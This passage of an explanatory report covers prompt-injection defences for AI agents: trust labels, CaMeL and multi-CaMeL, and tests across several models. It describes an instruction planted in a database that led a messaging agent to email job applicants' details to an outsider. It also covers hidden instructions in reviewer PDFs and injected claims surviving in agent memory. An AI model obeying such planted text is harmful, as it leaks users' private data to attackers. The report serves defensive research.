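The default for missing labels is riskier, because if a developer forgets to label a data source, the software treats its contents as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled sources should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but it would block more harmless actions until the developer had labelled everything. Microsoft also acknowledges that one untrusted item restricts the agent for the rest of the run, and that the software's approval requests include little explanation of why approval is needed.

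### When one agent passes text to another

Many systems now divide work among several agents, and a label can disappear when text moves between them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent read job applicants' details from a database, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some applicants, but the researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outsider.

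The first two agents correctly handled the database text as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted input from its user. The messaging agent's planning model acted on the planted instruction and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider, even though each agent had followed its own rules.

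The solution is to send the request and the data separately. In *multi-CaMeL*, the coordinating agent writes an instruction such as "send the attached text to the recipient" and passes the text in a variable, with its label. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the instruction. The software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. On average across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose rates without CaMeL were 36.1% and 24.6%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, though the researchers warn that attackers who adapt might still succeed against GPT-5.5.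 They also switched off CaMeL's rules about where data may go, so the test shows that an injection couldn't add actions but doesn't show whether it could falsify a message.

On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. Some loss is likely with any model, because CaMeL's planning model has to write its program before seeing any results. The researchers had to add detailed descriptions of what each tool returns, and developers would have to do the same for their own tools.

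### What a correct record leaves open

Even a perfect record of who supplied a text does not show that the text is true. Giovanny and colleagues point out that an application can store and sign a false statement correctly. A mail server can confirm that an invoice came from a supplier's real address, but not that the supplier is honest or that nobody has broken into the account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation, or code changes from a verified maintainer, might justify looser restrictions. Looser restrictions would let agents do more useful work, but would also make a maintainer's account more valuable to steal.

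A signature covers the whole stored file, including any words that the displayed view leaves out, so it does not prove that the user saw the text either. If ICML had signed the PDFs it sent to reviewers in 2026, the signatures would have been valid for the hidden instructions too. To show that a person approved what the model reads, an application has to record the exact version it displayed to that person and compare it with the model input.

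Summaries are hard to label because the model mixes its sources, and nobody can reliably tell which source influenced which sentence. The safe rule is to label the whole summary untrusted if any source was, but in a long conversation this soon applies to nearly everything. If the application drops the label instead, a stranger's claim can come back in a later session as part of the agent's own memory, as it could in OpenClaw's condensed histories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses labels based on estimates of how much each source contributed, which would restrict the agent less. But an estimate can be wrong, so relying on one would give up some of the certainty that makes label checks stronger than a classifier.
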